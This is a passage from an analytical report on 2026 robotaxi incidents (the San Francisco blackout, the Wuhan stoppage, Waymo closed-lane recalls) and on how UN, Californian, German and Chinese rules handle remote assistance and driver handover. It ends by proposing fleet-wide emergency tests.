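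Cars that block one another could cause such long requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith points to pictures of robotaxis obstructing other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Smith is speculating, and Waymo's account neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

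The order in which an agent answers robotaxis' requests can greatly affect how long it takes to clear a street. Suppose five robotaxis stand nose to tail in a narrow street and only the front one can move. An agent who starts at the front releases all five cars with five answers. An agent who works from the back each time releases only the front car with the first five answers and then has to begin again with the remaining four, so clearing the street takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 answers. At 30 seconds each, that is seven and a half minutes instead of two and a half. An agent who sees only one car's request at a time cannot choose the better order, so either the software or a supervisor has to choose it.

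Smith considers two other explanations. The blackout might have cut the cars' mobile connection, or the cars might have rejected all the agents' suggestions. A complete loss of connection is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account, in which requests reached the company and formed a backlog, but poor coverage in some streets could still have made things worse. Cars may also have rejected some suggestions, in which case more agents would not have freed those cars.

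Smith also questions whether a car counts as Level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for an answer where a human driver would not have paused. Smith argues that Level 3 might be a more accurate label. But a passenger in the back seat cannot take over as a Level 3 driver would, so that label would describe the car's dependence on help without specifying where the help should come from.

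### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service came to a halt in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers could not reach help.

That so many cars stopped together strongly suggests a shared cause rather than a separate fault in each car, but several shared failures could look the same from the street. The cars might have lost their network connection, received a faulty instruction or depended on a central computer that stopped responding. More remote operators would have helped only if the cars could still receive their advice. Otherwise, each car would have needed a way to continue to a safer place by itself, or someone would have had to go out and move it.

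The location also made stopping more dangerous. In San Francisco, a passenger could usually step out onto a pavement, but an elevated road may have no pavement and no exit within walking distance. Passengers there have to choose between staying in a stationary car in fast traffic and walking beside that traffic. They need to reach someone who can tell them which is safer, so the company needs a way of talking to them that still works when the system that drives or directs the cars fails.

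China later halted new robotaxi permits. The halt limits how quickly fleets can grow, and so how many cars the next shared failure could affect, but it does not by itself improve how cars already on the road recover.

### Closed lanes on American freeways

Later in 2026, after cars in San Francisco had stopped when they should have kept moving, Waymo cars repeatedly drove where they should not have been. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a defect that could lead a car to enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. The car either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

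The dates and numbers below come from The Washington Times (2026), Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car enters a construction zone in the Phoenix area |
| 19 April | Waymo cars do so five more times in the Phoenix area |
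| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

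At least 15 of these 24 incidents happened on three days. Robotaxis with the same software can misread the same closure in the same way, one after another. Human drivers also misread cones, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it. This shared dependency on software can cause failures without any loss of power or communication, and each car may appear to be working normally until it passes the cones.

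Remote assistance is poorly suited to catching such an error, because a car whose software classifies the lane as open is unlikely to request help. Once the first car had entered, someone at the company could in principle have directed the others away from that road, but only after noticing the problem, and a following car might be only seconds behind.

Repairs also took several attempts. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, the three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had seen earlier corrections and restrictions, and concluded that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody had reported a collision or an injury in the October and November incidents,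 but construction workers had been present in some of the zones.

Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. This kind of restriction is the quickest form of central control, because the company owns every car and can remove a whole class of road from their routes. Waymo had still not found a remedy for the underlying fault when it filed the November recall. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

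Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a late 2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo reported deploying the update. A company can quickly update thousands of cars, but it may learn only from further incidents that the update does not work.

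### Control from the roadside

Police officers and road workers normally control traffic with gestures, cones and their own vehicles, and expect drivers to understand the situation even without a sign. On about 10 November, the California Highway Patrol was running a rolling roadblock on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in this manoeuvre weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back from a hazard or work crew ahead.

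A Waymo car tried to overtake and moved briefly onto the shoulder. Officers kept control of it by blocking its way with a patrol car, not because it had recognized their directions. Hogan points out that a single patrol car sometimes has to hold back several lanes. An officer doing this could not easily leave a gap to chase one robotaxi, and people working further along the road might believe that no traffic was coming.

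The second recall Waymo filed on 19 November concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, although a human driver would have assumed the officer was still there. A similar error caused the Fort Totten train collision, when the control system treated a track as empty because it could no longer detect the train on it.

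Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update fixes a known case, but officers also need to know how the car has interpreted their signals. A human driver who sees a raised hand will usually nod or at least look at the officer, whereas with an empty car the officer can only wait to see whether it moves.

If gestures fail, an officer can call the company. California's 2026 rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an electronic request, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Those response times would be useful around a house fire, where the streets may stay closed for hours, but they are too long to protect a freeway work crew from an approaching car. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car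 covers nearly 900 metres in 30 seconds and about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

A fast answer also depends on whether Waymo's Event Response Team is free, and a citywide emergency would increase all of its tasks at once. An electronic request that reaches every car in an area could spare the team many individual calls, provided the cars can find their way out. In a blackout, they might have to cross several junctions where the traffic lights are out.

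Police officers sometimes move a car themselves. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions an officer in Nashville who moved a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. This can work even when the company's staff are too busy to answer, but it takes the officer away from other duties. During the blackout, police were already directing traffic at junctions. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of these vehicles.

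### Comparing the incidents

The incidents differ in what failed, and therefore in who could have put it right.

| Incident | What failed | What people could do | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout | Traffic lights, then the capacity to answer requests | Advise cars one by one, or suspend the service | Service stopped from Saturday evening to Sunday afternoon; waits for individual cars unclear |
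| Wuhan stoppage | Probably something the cars shared | Passengers could not reach help | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes | Driving software | Keep every car off freeways | Seven months from the first listed entry to the ban |
| Rolling roadblock | Driving software | Block the car with a patrol car | Probably seconds |
| Junction directed by hand | Driving software, when the officer was hidden | Signal to the car while in its view | Collision happened before anyone could correct the car |

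More staff would have helped most in San Francisco, where the cars could detect that they might need advice and request it. Extra staff would have done little to keep cars out of the closed lanes, because the cars apparently drove in without detecting the problem. In Wuhan, extra staff would have helped only if the cars and passengers could communicate with them.

Central control worked best for restricting service. Waymo could suspend service in a city or keep its cars off freeways with one decision for the whole fleet, but getting the cars to drive correctly took much longer. This suggests that a company should decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as a certain number of unanswered requests or a second car entering the same closure, so that staff don't have to make that decision while they are busiest.

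Suspending a fleet also requires a working link to the cars and somewhere for them to go. Parking the cars at the kerb is much easier before the streets are congested. If the fault lies in the central system, the company may be unable to send the instruction, so the cars need a safe response that does not depend on receiving it.

None of this required a person to react within half a second, as a platoon driver might have to. An officer at the rolling roadblock had to act quickly, but the patrol car was already in position.

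### Assistance that nobody notices

Reported incidents are weak evidence of how often remote assistance succeeds, because news reports and recalls cover public failures. When an agent confirms that a road is open and the car drives on, neither the passenger nor anyone outside is likely to notice. If Waymo's 70 agents each spent half their time answering requests, at 30 seconds per answer, they would handle about 100,000 requests a day. The real number could be much higher or lower, but even a small fraction of this estimate would far exceed the number of failures that reach the news.

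Known incidents are a poor guide to how often remote assistance fails. A remote assistant may approve a bad manoeuvre that causes no crash because another driver brakes, or a car may wait several minutes in a quiet street without anyone complaining. The school bus case came to light because an investigator examined the remote assistant's role, which does not happen after every traffic violation.

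The number of closed lanes that Waymo's cars encountered is also unknown, so the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November can't be converted into an error rate. Eleven errors in 1,000 encounters would be a serious weakness, while 11 in 100,000 might compare well with human drivers. Distance driven is a less useful measure because most of the miles were probably on ordinary streets. At the fleet's February rate of more than 4 million miles a week, there would have been about one incident every 2 million miles (3.3 million km), but the fleet had grown since then.

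The companies have much of the information needed to judge remote assistance. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection every week. For the San Francisco blackout, the most informative records would be the number of requests per minute, the longest waits and the number of cars that stayed stuck after receiving an answer. Waymo told the Senate that its average response time was "a matter of seconds". That could be accurate for the year as a whole even if some cars waited far longer during the blackout.

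## What vehicle regulations expect of the human

Every rule that lets a driver look away from the road, or lets a car drive with nobody in the driver's seat, depends on an assumption about how well people can intervene. UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for Level 3 cars, gives some of these assumptions in seconds, so they can be compared with the experiments. The rules for driverless fleets contain far fewer numbers.

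### The handover in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along roads where a physical barrier separates opposing directions of traffic. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues explain in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that the original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

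The amended text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe. The handover works as follows:

1. While driving itself, the car checks that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Without them it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a takeover request.
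2. If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it issues the request as soon as it detects the problem.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits, and makes the request more insistent within four seconds.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

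A car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 200 metres before stopping if it starts at 60 km/h, and about 520 metres if it starts at 130 km/h. On a fast motorway, the car therefore has to request a planned handover more than half a kilometre in advance.

The regulation requires the car to respond to an emergency without relying on the driver. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as it can if necessary, and it may also steer around the hazard. A system limited to 60 km/h has to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 2.8 seconds at that speed. To stop within 46 metres at 5 metres per second squared, the car has to start braking within 1.1 seconds, long before most drivers could take over.

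The minimal risk manoeuvre may begin at once, without the ten-second wait, only after a severe failure of the car or its automation.

### How ten seconds compares with the experiments

Ten seconds is a fairly generous time budget, since the average takeover time in the experiments Liang and colleagues reviewed, plus the recommended buffer after it, is 8.65 seconds. Some drivers would still miss the deadline, and their safety would then depend on where the car stops. The slowest truck driver in Zhang's first experiment took 11.3 seconds, although that request was not urgent.

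Drivers who do respond may need longer than ten seconds to recover fully. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to normal. A driver who takes over in the ninth second could therefore still be less attentive than normal well after the automation has switched off.

The availability check shows that the driver is awake, but a person can blink and move their head while reading emails. According to an earlier UNECE text of the regulation, the car must also suspend anything on its built-in displays that is unrelated to driving when it issues a takeover request. This removes one distraction, but the driver can still use a phone or tablet, and hand-held devices caused some of the longest delays in the experiments.

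Some people may keep watching the road even when the rules let them stop. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through Dutch traffic jams but was driven by a hidden human. They told the assessors they did not have to watch the road, but most did. The assessors also wanted to know why the car was handing over control. But they judge driving for a living, and each session lasted only two to three hours, so a commuter who has used the system every day for a year might behave very differently.

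The regulation also describes a second, much faster hypothetical driver as a benchmark for the automation. In its guidance on avoiding collisions, this careful driver is already watching the road and takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The total of 1.15 seconds is realistic for an attentive person but would be a poor estimate for someone who first has to take over.

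For a connected vehicle, the following distance may matter more than the ten seconds. The original 2021 text, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum time headway of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 27 metres. A compliant car stays much further back than the trucks in the German platoon trial, so the regulation's time budget was not meant for a driver 10 or 15 metres behind another vehicle.

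Regulation 157 also covers heavy vehicles, but few drivers now depend on these rules. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because demand is weak, the hardware is expensive and the systems work only in narrow conditions.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The regulations consist of two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

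Neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation has yet changed what every manufacturer must do. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Each country decides through its own procedures what to adopt from the global technical regulation. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules.

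Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and lorries. It relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a "safety case", according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the draft global text set no numerical performance requirements, so it had no equivalent of Regulation 157's ten seconds.

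The rules leave most of the subject of remote operators for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. According to the proposal, Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". Another GlobalAutoRegs (2026) document lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the first version does not address.

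A vehicle that cannot continue must bring itself to a safe condition through a **minimal risk manoeuvre**, but the manufacturer has a lot of freedom in choosing how. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle could stop in the lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE proposed guidance under which vehicles must aim for a safe place whether or not they have a human to fall back on.

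Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of in-service report in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. However, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that the draft does not require a report when a vehicle completes its manoeuvre but stops somewhere unsafe. A robotaxi stranded on an elevated road in Wuhan might therefore count as having stopped successfully and go unreported.

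Poor remote assistance could also go unnoticed. Draft guidance had listed remote intervention that departs from the safety case as a reportable failure, but a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would delete that item because it is not one of the driving requirements in the relevant part of the regulation. By contrast, Consumer Reports wants American rules to require companies to report whether remote staff were involved in an incident and how far their vehicles drive.

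### Who must be able to help a driverless car

National and state rules are more specific about remote staff, but they do not agree on what a remote person is for.

| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | How fast | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless vehicles | Trained remote assistants or remote drivers | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials, two minutes to direct a fleet out of an emergency area | No limit in the state's summary |
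| Germany, technical supervision | A qualified person who can approve manoeuvres or switch off the automation | At once when the car signals that it must be switched off | No fixed limit |
| Germany, remote driving | A remote driver | Continuously | One at a time |
| China, driverless taxis | A remote safety officer | No set number of seconds | At most three |

California finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026, and some provisions take effect later than others. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. The two time limits in the table concern emergencies, so neither caps how long an ordinary passenger may wait in a stuck car. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open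 Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to propose a manoeuvre and give the technical supervisor enough time to assess it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must contact the passengers immediately if it enters a minimal risk condition. This duty is reasonable when one car stops, but a supervisor responsible for 50 stopped cars cannot speak to all their passengers immediately. Remote driving has had its own ordinance since December 2025. Its draft (German government, 2024) left the existing rules on automated driving unchanged.

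**China.** The transport ministry's trial guidance of December 2023 allows fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas, with the city government's consent, and requires at least one officer for every three vehicles. The Coventry experiment does little to support this ratio, since participants did better with five to seven vehicles than with three. However, participants did not have to provide the help themselves, whereas a safety officer may have to. China's representative told the UN working group that its own regulation would add more detailed provisions to the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

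### Safe for one vehicle, unsafe for many

None of these rules appears to require a test in which many vehicles need help at once. The tests in Regulation 157 involve one automated car at a time, with other vehicles as obstacles. The new UN text calls for vehicles to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. An authority could apply this to a whole fleet, but the text sets no limit on how many vehicles may stop at the same time.

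Germany requires a driverless vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its radio connection. This is the safe choice for one car with a broken antenna, but if a mobile network fails across a city, every car that follows the rule will stop at about the same time, and the supervisors will be unable to reach any of them.

According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a police diversion may send a driverless truck onto a road outside the conditions it can handle, and the truck may have to stop. If several trucks from one company reach the same diversion, they could block the road that officials were using to keep traffic moving.

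California comes closest to regulating the fleet as a whole. The two-minute rule covers a company's whole fleet, according to Automotive Fleet. The state can also limit fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it. These powers help during or after a failure, but they do not show in advance that the company can cope with one.

None of these regimes includes a test in which a platoon loses its communication link while the leader brakes. The 1.6-second headway in Regulation 157 avoids the problem by keeping vehicles farther apart, but a platoon with 0.3-second headways would need such a test, in which the following vehicle brakes automatically without help from its driver.

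### Ratios or fleet tests

A fixed ratio is easy to understand and inspect. It also guarantees some spare capacity, which a company has a financial reason to cut on quiet days. If every car in a fleet requests help at the same moment, and each needs one answer, the last car waits

(cars per operator − 1) × time per answer.

Fleet size makes no difference, because a larger fleet also has more operators. The table uses this formula for the whole fleet. For a tenth of the fleet, the assumption is that the operators share the requests as evenly as possible.

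| Cars per operator | Whole fleet, 30-second answers | Whole fleet, 5-minute answers | A tenth of the fleet, 5-minute answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 min | 10 min | No wait |
| 20 | 9.5 min | 95 min | 5 min |
| 43 | 21 min | 3.5 hours | 20 min |

Waymo's published staffing in February 2026 corresponds to the last row. At China's ratio, Waymo's November fleet of 4,488 cars would need about 1,500 people on duty at any time, compared with about 105 at Waymo's own.

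The table also supports the industry's case against fixed ratios. A fleet with 20 cars per operator and short answers clears its queue about as fast as one with three cars per operator and long answers, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how long people wait. A fixed ratio would give companies less reason to improve their software, since a company that halved its requests would have to keep the same staff. More staff would also do little about some failures, such as the closed-lane errors.

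These are good arguments against a permanent staffing ratio, but they do not justify leaving staffing entirely to the companies. Unless companies disclose how often their vehicles need help, outsiders cannot judge whether a low ratio reflects good software or too few staff.

Regulators could instead limit how long cars may wait for help in a specified emergency. A company might have to show that if a tenth of its cars in a city request help within ten minutes, none waits in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. It could run the test with real staff and simulated cars, then repeat it with one support centre out of service. A separate test could measure how many cars reach a safe place by themselves when they lose their network connection. Companies with better software could then pass with fewer staff.

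Such a test would still need a realistic emergency. Cars that all need the same simple confirmation are much easier to help than cars blocking one another after an earthquake, and a company could prepare for the scenario it expects. The regulator would need to vary the scenario and check the assumed answer times against records from real incidents.

Penalties for individual operators are a poor substitute for these requirements, because operators do not decide how many people are on shift. In its work on the criminal liability of remote drivers, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has proposed a new statutory defence and examined when the company should be responsible instead.

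The UN rules could allow for fleet tests without a new treaty, since a manufacturer could include the results in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group has sought permission to draft amendments to both texts, and the group's next meeting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. California could act sooner by using its power over fleet size to stop a company from adding cars in a city until the company passes the tests.
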